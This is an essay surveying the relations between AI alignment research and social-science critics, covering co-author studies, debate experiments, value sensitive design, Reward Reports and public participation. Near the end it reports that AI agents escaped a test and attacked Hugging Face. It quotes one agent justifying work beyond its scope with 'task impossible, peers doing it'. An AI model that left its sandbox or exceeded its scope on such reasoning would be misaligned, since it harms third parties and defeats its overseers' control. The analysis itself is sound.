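David Moats and Nick Seaver tried to bring the two sides together by asking practising data scientists to analyse a collection of critical social science about data science. The data scientists were to use their own tools, such as topic modelling, which sorts texts into themes by the words they contain. Moats and Seaver hoped to provoke a discussion of what the critics said and of what such tools might miss. *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games* (Moats and Seaver, 2019) describes the planning and people's reactions, and the remark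 in its title suggests that at least one person saw the invitation as a mind game. Moats and Seaver concluded that part of the trouble lies in unexamined assumptions about how data science and its critics ought to relate.

The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group that includes data scientists and other researchers, read the commentary in 2022. Huw Day (2022), who summarised the discussion under the same title, reports that members found the commentary interesting but could see no way for the participants to succeed. Some thought the data scientists should simply have read the papers and talked about them. Members also observed that social scientists like to leave a question open to provoke debate, while data scientists try to answer it, and that people with technical training are expected to sound certain even when they don't know.

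The members' complaint about the design is fair, because the critics could have said that a topic model missed the argument whether it sorted their articles neatly or badly. The data scientists expected a task with a right answer, while Moats and Seaver had designed one to make them doubt their tools. But the exercise was an early pilot, and it exposed a disagreement that a more polite workshop might have hidden.

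### What counts as a problem

People who say they work on "alignment" may be working on different problems. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three uses of the word. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend. Others also consider its effects on society, and call it misaligned if it worsens inequality or spreads misinformation. A third group wants to prevent future systems from pursuing their own goals and escaping human control.

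These aims can conflict. Suppose developers retrain a hospital's chatbot and it then invents fewer drug interactions. Anyone worried about harm to patients will welcome this. According to Jha and colleagues, someone worried about an AI takeover may object to research that reduces such errors unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because the research makes models more competent. The two could agree on every measurement of the chatbot and still disagree about whether the work was a good idea, though more contact between them would at least show them why.

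The word "sociotechnical" causes similar trouble. Dönmez and Falenska's July 2026 review of papers on language models uses "sociotechnical alignment" to mean making a system's behaviour socially desirable. They searched 37,260 abstracts for at least two keywords such as "moral" or "preferences", then narrowed the results by automatic topic sorting. Three annotators read the remaining titles and abstracts and identified 281 papers that were about alignment, dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus.

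Automatic clustering put only 66 of the 281 papers in groups concerned mainly with values, morals or culture. Researchers who did use social theory mostly chose theories that come with a questionnaire, such as Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values or Geert Hofstede's scales for comparing national cultures. Dönmez and Falenska recommend these frameworks too. They cite Selbst and colleagues on the first page but ask how a model should behave, whereas Selbst and colleagues also wanted designers to consider the judge who reads the model's score. An engineer who followed the review's advice would read far more social science than most engineers do, but might never come across Suchman or Jasanoff.

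### Systems that nobody has built

Alignment researchers often study today's models as stand-ins for more powerful ones. Scholars who study technologies by watching people make and use them have no obvious way to study machines that don't exist. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the danger Wiener warned of in 1960 comes from the idea of a very capable machine, regardless of how people use it.

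Some social scientists accept future dangers as a proper subject but object to how others study them. In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI. Nelson (2026) argues in the journal *Daedalus* that social scientists are good at putting apparently unprecedented things into historical context. This is a strength, but precedents can also mislead. Someone who had placed language models in the history of expert systems might have expected them to fail abruptly outside a much narrower range of subjects than they did.

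Scholars can also study the people who make the forecasts. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues ask how researchers concerned with AI's gravest risks formed a community and keep it going. "Epistemic culture" is the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's term for the practices by which a scientific field decides what it knows. Ahmed and colleagues examined four such practices in AI safety: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these practices hold together a community with shared moral convictions, many of them from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions).

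Ahmed and colleagues maintain that outsiders must understand this mixture of moral conviction and factual claims before they can evaluate the claims. It helps to know that the same donors fund the forecasters and the people who act on the forecasts. But a forecast can be right even if its authors met through a career-advice charity. Bloor's rule would also require studying the community's critics in the same way, who have forums, funders and convictions of their own. Ahmed and colleagues say they leave parallel communities aside to describe one in detail.

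Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. The post drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't find the main point, the poster explained that someone else had written it, and the other comment was about formatting. None of the comments discussed the argument, though three are poor evidence of what a community thinks.

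### Journals, forums and funders

AI ethics and AI safety researchers publish differently, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to account for this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* before they could compare the two fields' ideas. They collected 1,770 AI ethics papers from the proceedings of that field's two main conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. They left out blog posts, although they note that researchers often discuss the latest safety work there.

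Scholars in science and technology studies mostly write journal articles and books, and an ethnographer's book about a laboratory may appear several years after her first visit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI safety researchers as preferring to publish faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to wait for a journal. By the time a sociologist's criticism of a method appears in print, its users may have moved on to another.

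The two communities also get their money from different places. Sociologists and anthropologists generally depend on university posts and public research grants. Transformer reports that government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so non-profit groups turn to donors who worry about very powerful AI. One such donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million to work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of this arrangement more credible. Such a donor has good reason to pay for tests of dangerous abilities, but much less reason to fund two years of fieldwork in a benefits office.

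Academics helped to create this separation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Researchers whom universities don't take seriously will probably look for colleagues and money elsewhere, and may then lose the habit of explaining themselves to outsiders. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities told him they avoided academic venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write academic papers, and were too busy.

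### Counting co-authors

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure the separation. The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 609, fewer than one in ten, matched keywords from both lists.

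Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people on the same side. If authors had chosen co-authors without regard to side, the figure would have been about 50%.

The gap is large, but some of it comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers. If two people write a paper on reward hacking together, that paper makes both more likely to get the safety label, so co-authors tend to share a label almost by definition.

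These people can't be "exclusively focused" on one side either. By Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because it would count toward both authors' records. The links across the divide must therefore involve authors who have worked on both subjects. These "mixed" authors make up 51% of the network.

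The researchers also shuffled the labels at random among the authors and recalculated several of their results.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between the two sides that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors who can reach each other within five links | 16.9% | 21.5% |

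The last row is better evidence of a divide than the finding Roytburg and Miller emphasise, that a few people connect the two fields. The shuffled figures show that a few people would connect almost any two groups in this network. But safety and ethics researchers are about a fifth less likely to be within five links of each other than they are when the labels are shuffled.

In such co-author counts, "AI ethics" covers much more than science and technology studies, which Roytburg and Miller list as one root of the field, alongside critical theory and applied ethics. A computer scientist who improves a statistical test for bias counts as an ethics author, while an anthropologist who publishes in journals doesn't appear in the data. The study therefore measures a gap between two groups who both publish at computing conferences. Scholars in science and technology studies are probably further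 from alignment researchers than these two groups are from each other, but counting co-authors at these 12 conferences has not established this.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used titles and abstracts to compare the topics of papers on ethics and safety. Ethics researchers had long written about injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but they seldom work on these problems together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for conferences where each side presents its priorities in its own session and nobody asks how they fit together. This probably does less damage than open hostility, but it also makes it easy for each side to reinvent the other's ideas.

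### An invitation to social scientists

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The paper discusses debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which has won. The method depends on people being able to recognise the better argument, and Irving and Askell didn't know how often people could. They proposed to find out by using human debaters in place of the machines. For example, two experts might debate a question from their field in front of a judge who knew nothing about it. Such experiments could rule out bad designs before any machine could debate well. To run them, Irving and Askell wanted colleagues who understood human thinking and could design rigorous experiments.

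Later that year, the sociologist Mona Sloane and the anthropologist Emanuel Moss objected to invitations of this kind. In *AI's social sciences deficit*, a comment excerpted by the design consultancy Experientia, they welcomed the interest in social science but thought it misguided to frame social issues only in ways that researchers can measure in a laboratory or a thought experiment. "AI does not fail people in a lab; it fails them in real life," they wrote. They wanted technologists to draw on the full range of the social sciences, including qualitative research.

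Irving and Askell's invitation to social scientists was closer to cognitive science than to sociology. They needed to know how a judge reasons, which they could study in a room with two debaters. A sociologist would also want to know who becomes a judge, which questions are debated and what happens to the people who lose. A system that learns to win debates also learns to predict what its judges will accept, which may differ from what is right. Similarly, a program that predicted court verdicts perfectly would be useful to lawyers, but its accuracy would not show that the verdicts were just.

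Still, Irving and Askell asked how often a lay judge can see through a skilled debater's false argument, and fieldwork could not have answered that question. In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which language models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The result is encouraging for debate as a way to check facts, but every question in the experiment had a correct answer, unlike the council's question about whether robots may use the narrow pavement.

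### What the engineers complain about

Some data scientists interviewed about their critics said that common criticisms lacked technical detail or were based on mistakes about the methods. They also resented the suggestion that they never thought about ethics, since they constantly made careful judgements about what to measure and which errors mattered. Forsythe might have recognised this complaint, because it is about work that outsiders leave out of their descriptions.

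Some of the criticism discussed earlier contains such mistakes. Gilbert misdescribed what the human knows in the cooperative game, and the claim that machines need a fixed list of situations no longer holds for language models. In both cases, part of the objection still holds after the mistake is corrected, but an engineer who finds an error on the first page may stop reading before reaching that part.

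Another complaint is that even accurate criticism is hard to use. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". A demand for justice or inclusion may be right and still not specify what to change in a model's training. Science and technology studies scholars would reply that some problems don't lie in the model. If poorer commuters lose their buses, the remedy may be a condition in the fleet's licence. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves the engineer who asked with nothing to do.

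The most serious complaint is that critics dismiss severe risks. Some critics argue that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about them, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured people's opinions after they read a short text, so they don't show whether grants or researchers' time have moved from one problem to the other.

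Both sides also argue against caricatures of each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention the beliefs that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist and that AI ethics is only about fair algorithms. Lazar and Nelson don't fit the caricature of critics who ignore the future, since they wrote about potential dangers as well as current ones. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents doesn't fit the usual division between future risks and present harms either. Safety researchers had warned for years that capable systems might escape from a test, and when these agents did, they harmed a real company.

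## What do the critics propose instead, and does it answer the engineers' problem?

An engineer who accepts every criticism so far still has to set w, the delivery robot's penalty for disturbing a pedestrian. She can't avoid the choice by leaving w out of the formula, because the program then behaves as if w were 0. Critics have proposed ways to change how she chooses the number, who else has a say in it, and how the town can revise it once the robots are on the street. Some of these critics are scholars in science and technology studies, but more of them trained in computing or engineering.

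### Critical technical practice

Philip Agre, who described how developers reorganise work into a "grammar of action", began by building AI programs. Agre (1997) recounts how he came to doubt the field as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AI programs of the time worked out a plan before they acted, and Agre wanted to know whether people do the same in daily life. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, developed a method they called intermediation. When something small went wrong while Agre was washing up, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal, he wrote down the whole episode. He then called this kind of recurring trouble a "hassle", a term general enough to fit other activities but specific enough to matter to a programmer. After that he noticed hassles everywhere, and each new episode raised questions that changed his ideas.

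The best-known result was Pengi, a program that Agre and Chapman presented in 1987. It played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi kept track of things by their role at that moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and chose each move based on the current situation in the game. A conventional program would have kept a model of every block and bee and calculated a sequence of moves.

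Agre called this way of working critical technical practice. Mateas's *Reflective HCI Workshop* (2003) describes it as technical work that questions its own philosophical and cultural foundations and uses those questions to find new technical possibilities. In his book *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre set out to move AI research from abstract processes in the head to concrete activity in the world.

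Colleagues told Agre that if his ideas were any good, he would use them to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He thought this was unfair, because a field needs room for criticism that doesn't come with a new system, and because AI researchers used words such as "plan" so loosely that they could describe any program he built as more of the same. He was probably right about the vocabulary, but his colleagues' demand was also reasonable, since Pengi, a working program, is better evidence than his notebooks that a program can act without a plan.

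Few people have followed Agre's example in systems that the public has to live with. The later cases named in *Michael Mateas responds* are closer to art. *Office Plant #1* is a sculpture that moves in response to the content of incoming email, and *Terminal Time* makes ideologically slanted historical documentaries from an audience's reactions. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) returns to Agre's view of AI as a kind of philosophy in mathematical form, with metaphors and assumptions inherited from its history.

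The robot's designer could use intermediation. After a month of writing down what happens when people meet on narrow pavements, she would probably replace her count of "disturbances" with several counts, including one of people who have to turn back. These would be better measures, but she could not learn from her notes how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to spare someone from turning back.

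### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and her colleagues in human–computer interaction developed value sensitive design from the 1990s onwards. They recommended three kinds of investigation, repeated throughout a project. In the conceptual investigation, designers ask whom the technology will affect, including people who never use it, and what the values at stake mean. In the empirical one, they study what those people think and do. In the technical one, they examine how features help or hinder a value, and change the design.

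Around 2000, Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten applied the method to cookies, the small files that websites store on people's computers. They chose informed consent as the value and broke it down into conditions, for example that people receive the relevant information, understand it and can freely refuse. They judged existing web browsers against these conditions and modified the Mozilla browser so that users could see cookies arriving while they read a page and find out what each one did.

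*Values as Hypotheses* (2015), by Nassim JafariNaimi (the critic of trolley-style reasoning), Lisa Nathan and Ian Hargraves, objects that value sensitive design still has designers identify values first and apply them afterwards. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, it proposes treating a value as a hypothesis about what a situation calls for, which people test by acting on it. Gilbert similarly writes that "purpose is not something we put into tools". He thinks people work out what they want partly by using the tools.

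This objection is a little unfair to Friedman, whose method goes back and forth between the three investigations, and who held that values depend on how people use a technology as well as on its features. But the later history of cookies supports it. European websites now ask visitors for consent on almost every visit, and many people click the nearest button without reading. Friedman's team did not design these consent banners, but the banners show how a value can be built into an interface and still lose most of its purpose.

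### Responsible innovation and participatory design

In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a framework for responsible innovation. They wanted researchers to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on their own assumptions, include other people in the discussion, and respond by changing course. The last requirement is the most demanding, because researchers can meet the other three without changing their project.

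Their case was SPICE, a British project on whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the planet. Its scientists planned to test some equipment in 2011 by pumping water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above an airfield. Although the water would have hurt nobody, the research councils that paid for the project set up a "stage gate", at which an independent panel questioned the scientists. The panel was satisfied about safety and regulation but asked for more work on how the scientists would explain the project, what it might lead to, and how they would find out what the public thought. The councils postponed the test, and in 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people involved in the project.

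SPICE shows that deliberation can stop a project at a definite point, and that a harmless test can raise serious questions about what comes next. The deliberation worked because the councils controlled the money. A company that pays for its own research faces no similar requirement to stop and deliberate unless a government imposes one.

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say in the computers that employers were bringing into workplaces. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues applied it to an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organisations that need it. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients first discussed which facts should matter, such as distance and local poverty. Each participant then compared pairs of possible recipients, or wrote rules by hand, until she was satisfied with the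 resulting model of her views. The algorithm treated each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go. Participants also considered how much each group's votes should count.

The voting resembles the system that Noothigattu and his colleagues built from the Moral Machine's data, but the people in Pittsburgh helped to choose the units, could inspect and correct their own models, and knew the charity whose decisions would be affected. Lee and her colleagues found that the algorithm would have distributed past donations more equitably without making deliveries less efficient. The case answers an engineer's question about as directly as any the critics can offer, because it produced a working formula. But it depended on a small charity whose participants broadly agreed on what the food was for, unlike the parties to the dispute about robots on the pavement.

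Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, report that specialists in participatory design worry about organisations that adopt the method but leave out what is essential to it. For example, the robot company could truthfully say that the public took part even if residents chose the robots' colour but had no say in their route.

### Hard choices

Dobbe and colleagues begin by distinguishing normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy, which engineers tend to treat as the same thing. Under normative uncertainty, an answer exists and the machine has to learn it. Under normative indeterminacy, people have not yet agreed on a standard, so there is nothing to learn. A designer who doesn't know whether pedestrians would set w at 4 or 40 is uncertain, and more data will help. If the town has never decided whether robots belong on pavements at all, data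 about pedestrians' behaviour cannot substitute for that decision.

Dobbe and colleagues use the ancient puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap to explain how people respond to this problem. Suppose the town bans robots from "crowded" pavements. One person might hold that a pavement becomes crowded at an exact number of people, even if nobody knows that number. Philosophers call this view epistemicism, and Dobbe and colleagues connect it with value alignment, in which a machine learns people's preferences from what they do. A second person might hold that no measurement could capture what crowding is like for everyone, and refuse to let a machine judge it. This view is called ontic incomparabilism. A third person might say that "crowded" means whatever a community agrees it means. Dobbe and colleagues associate this attitude with research on fairness, which offers many definitions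 and leaves others to choose among them.

Gilbert's position depends on rejecting the first two views. His dissertation argues that a machine cannot passively learn the structure of human activities, but that AI can help to model or develop them. He therefore disagrees with alignment researchers who expect to find people's values in their behaviour, and with critics who want to keep AI out of human affairs. He thinks both groups assume that the good has a fixed definition, which the researchers want to encode and the critics want to protect. This helps to explain why he could admire the cooperative game between human and robot without believing that anyone could play it on a real road.

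The classification is rough. Someone may want to ban facial recognition simply because they think it is dangerous, without holding any theory about the limits of description. But engineers can use the distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy to judge when to stop collecting data and ask someone to decide.

A "hard choice", a term Dobbe and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is one between options that matter about equally but in such different ways that neither is better and they are not equal either. They expect such choices at four stages of building a system. The robot's case shows what each might involve:

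| Stage | The dilemma | An example with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Including more people or reaching a decision | Waiting for the views of residents who missed the meetings, or voting without them |
| Featurisation | Leaving a feature out or putting it in badly | Ignoring wheelchairs, or having cameras label people as disabled |
| Optimisation | Meeting the specification or working well in practice | Passing every test, or coping with a street the tests didn't foresee |
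| Integration | Exit or voice | Letting people avoid the robots, or giving them a way to change the rules |

The second row complicates an earlier criticism. A robot that can't recognise a wheelchair user may force her to turn back, but one that can recognise her collects information about her health whenever she goes out. An engineer told only to "add the missing category" would not have noticed the choice between these outcomes. The last row matters more for pavement robots than for most products. A customer who dislikes an app can delete it, but a pedestrian who dislikes the robots may have no other way to the shops, so she needs a say in how they are used.

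In discussing the optimisation stage, Dobbe and colleagues reverse the engineers' definitions of verification and validation, describing verification as building the right system and validation as building it right. They also report no trial of the framework.

### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that designers and regulators complete a document before a system goes into use, explaining what the system optimises and why. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues turned this into a document that developers keep revising after release. They had noticed that existing documentation describes a model or a dataset at one moment, whereas a system in use changes its surroundings.

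They distinguish three kinds of feedback. When the robot swerves to avoid a pram, it is responding to what its sensors detect (control feedback). When engineers retrain it on last month's complaints, the data change its policy (behaviour feedback). When pedestrians start to avoid the street, the activity itself has shifted (exogenous feedback), and the robot's reward usually contains no measure of that. A report has six sections, which the robot company might fill in like this:

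| Section | A possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The company runs the robots under a licence from the town |
| Optimisation intent | Fast deliveries, with w at 4; the company also counts pedestrians, outside the reward |
| Institutional interface | Residents can contest a route, and the council must reply |
| Implementation | The reward counts every disturbance equally |
| Evaluation | Ten thousand simulated trips, with no prams among the simulated pedestrians |
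| System maintenance | Yearly review, or sooner if the number of pedestrians falls by a tenth |

With this report, a fall in pedestrian numbers would trigger a review even if the robot's reward had risen because people were avoiding the street. The changelog in the last section would record the company's response. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a group of affected people with the power to demand an audit could also act as a trigger.

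They tested the form by working with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve through user feedback, to write a report on it. The report raised questions that a description of the model alone would not have, such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. They don't report that Meta changed anything as a result, so the case shows that outsiders can fill in the form for a real product, but not that doing so improves the product. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends extending the approach to systems that developers don't describe as reinforcement learning, provided those systems take in data from their surroundings to serve a goal set by designers.

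A Reward Report would have given the wheelchair user a document to read and an entry to dispute. But if the company fills in the form itself, it can accurately write "none" under stakeholders with a veto.

### The fleet and the buses

Gilbert separates three kinds of deliberation and assigns each to different people. He draws the distinction using the dispute over the driverless fleet's trips downtown, which might leave poorer commuters without their buses.

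Designers deliberate about which features of the activity the model must represent, which Gilbert calls sociotechnical specification. Suppose 9,000 residents would each save 10 minutes a day with the new service, while 1,000 bus commuters would lose their route and travel for 40 minutes longer. A model that adds up travel time would show a net saving of 50,000 minutes a day, so designers relying on it would recommend the service. If the company takes over the bus routes, as it has offered to do, the commuters may no longer lose time. But if its fare is $3 higher each way, someone who works 220 days a year pays an extra $1,320, which a model of travel time leaves out.

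When transport planners deliberate about the system, they ask what feedback they need to protect the wider activity. Gilbert calls this normative cybernetics. If some passengers leave the buses for the fleet, fare income falls, and the operator may run a bus every 20 minutes instead of every ten. The average wait then rises from five minutes to ten, so more passengers leave. A planner who monitored only the fleet's punctuality would miss this, and would need to track the buses as well.

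The remaining question concerns the domain, public transport itself. Is it there to save as much time as possible, or to make sure everyone can get to work? Gilbert gives this question to a public utilities commission and calls the deliberation "machine politics". Designers should present the commission with options it can understand, such as special lanes on the highway or direct control of the fleet by the city, and members of the public should be able to support or reject them. The commission might let the company expand only if it matches the bus fare, and keep the buses running until there is a year of evidence. Gilbert doesn't say what the commission should decide.

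Gilbert does not object to measurement. He proposes an index for automated vehicles, modelled on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and living standards so that governments don't judge progress by income alone. His index would measure effects on economic mobility, the environment, local communities and infrastructure. Engineers could optimise for it, which makes it one of the more practical suggestions in his work. But anyone who combined the measures into one score would have to decide how much each counts relative to the others, as the robot's designer does with w. Gilbert treats the measures as provisional and invites others to revise them.

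### What AI developers have taken up

Some researchers inside AI companies now evaluate more than the model. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating safety at three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. They found that most existing tests covered only the first level.

In a medical experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the British public who consulted the same models about the same cases identified one less than 34.5% of the time, and did no better than people who used their ordinary sources of information. People often gave the models incomplete information or didn't follow their suggestions. The models are now old and newer ones may ask better questions, but only a test with people could have revealed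 the gap. Such tests still don't show what happens to a clinic when half its patients consult a chatbot first.

Developers have also asked the public about the principles they train models to follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to write statements about how a chatbot should behave and to vote on each other's. They received 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic's staff turned the most widely supported statements into written principles and trained a model on them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and was about as capable. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide in 2025 and revised some of its rules for its models in response.

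The disability principle is good evidence that public input can change a product, and it is close to what the wheelchair user wanted from the robot. The participants in both exercises had more influence than players of the Moral Machine, but no more right to it, because the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

Other researchers want to change institutions along with models. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that a model can serve its operator faithfully and still do harm if the operator's own aims are bad for people. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, offer a way to examine the organisations that do the aligning. Companies decide who rates a model's answers, how much to pay the raters and what to do when they disagree. Sarkar and Faik ask whether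 such decisions follow the habits of a market, a profession, a state or a community. An analyst can look for typical phrases in company documents, such as "value for money", or interview the people involved, and then ask which existing institutions the system may disrupt. Sarkar and Faik illustrate the method briefly with an AI tutor but don't test whether companies make better decisions after such an analysis.

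Andrew Critch, who has long worked on the risk that AI could destroy humanity, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in safety or alignment is safe in itself. Whether it helps depends on who uses it and for what. If researchers make a model better at doing what its user wants, companies can sell it sooner, and a reckless user can ask it to help build something more dangerous. Critch concluded that safety researchers need a social model, meaning an explicit account of how people, businesses and governments will apply their results.

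Alignment researchers can reply that a technique needn't be safe in every society to be worth developing. If the greatest danger is that nobody can control advanced systems, better control probably helps even though some people will misuse it. But this reply depends on a forecast about how people will behave, so it supports Critch's demand that researchers state such forecasts openly. The social model he asks for is still narrower than what Gilbert wants, because a researcher could construct it alone, without giving anyone else a say in what she builds.

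### Winner's charge, and how deliberation ends

In a 1993 article, Langdon Winner accused social constructivists in his own field, such as Pinch and Bijker, of opening the "black box" of technology and finding it empty. Pinch and Bijker had explained how one design of bicycle prevailed over others. Winner complained that such scholars paid little attention to what a technology does to people once it is adopted, overlooked groups who never had a voice in the design, and avoided judging whether the result was good. A scholar who studied the bus dispute in this way could describe how every group understood "good service" without saying whether the commuters had suffered an injustice.

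The proposals partly answer Winner, since they tell designers to do some things and not others. Dobbe and colleagues even start from his claim that technologies are political. But most of the advice is about procedure. Suppose the commission holds its hearings in the evening, listens to everyone, and then votes to end the buses because 9,000 people gain and 1,000 lose. The commuters were consulted, so a critic who thinks the decision is wrong needs a principle, perhaps that no one should lose the means of getting to work so that others can shop faster. Machine ethicists have been trying to state such principles, and the critics need their help here.

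In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) considers the proposal to align AI with principles chosen by a fair process. He finds this more plausible than looking for the one correct set of values, but observes that people must then agree on what a fair process is. Public hearings and Reward Reports require the same kind of agreement.

Engineers will also want to know when deliberation ends. Dobbe and colleagues offer a partial rule: designers must settle in advance any open question that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the rest for the people affected to work out as they use it. If people cannot agree and keep objecting, not building the system should remain an option. This rule depends on what counts as successful operation. The company may call the robots a success if parcels arrive on time, while a wheelchair user may not. Refusing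 to build can also do harm, because if driverless cars would prevent deaths, people will die while the discussion continues.

Public bodies already make decisions while people still disagree, by voting on a fixed date and allowing appeals. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission heard hours of public comment and then voted three to one to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire crews. In October, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The commission's vote let the companies proceed while leaving open whether the decision was right, and another agency could still intervene. The city could object but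 had no veto, so the case also shows how much depends on which body gets the final vote.

### Participation at scale, and systems that act first

The people of one town can meet to discuss its delivery robots, but a company can't hold a meeting with the hundreds of millions of people who use the largest chatbots. Consulting a random sample costs much less. But if one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten wheelchair users, too few to show how they differ among themselves. Organisers can deliberately recruit more, but they first have to know that wheelchair use matters. Taking part also takes time, and companies don't always pay participants for it.

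One way to reduce the burden is to decide only general questions nationally and leave particular ones to local people. A national sample of people might agree that robots must not block disabled people, while a town decides which of its pavements are too narrow for robots. Complaints also help, because they come from people who have met problems nobody thought to ask about. They work only if the company has to answer them, so the entry on contesting a route matters more than most other entries in the robot's Reward Report.

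A capable system may also do serious harm before any institution can meet. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably played a role in the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the attack had ended. A yearly or monthly review would have been useless. Großmann quotes from METR's investigation one agent's explanation for continuing with something it had described as outside the intended scope: "task impossible, peers doing it". He argues that even individually aligned agents can form a harmful group, so testing each model separately would not be enough.

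Institutions can do much of their deliberating beforehand. A stock exchange decides in advance how large a fall in prices will halt trading, so it doesn't have to call a meeting during a crash. A regulator could likewise decide which events must stop a training run and who has the authority to stop it. Dobbe and colleagues ask for failsafe procedures and named responsibilities of this kind. But a rule to stop a run if an agent leaves its test environment is useless unless engineers can detect that the agent has left. Großmann therefore wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional measures rather than replace them. If the town wants to be able to halt every robot within a minute, the council has to write that requirement into the licence, and somebody has to build and test the switch.
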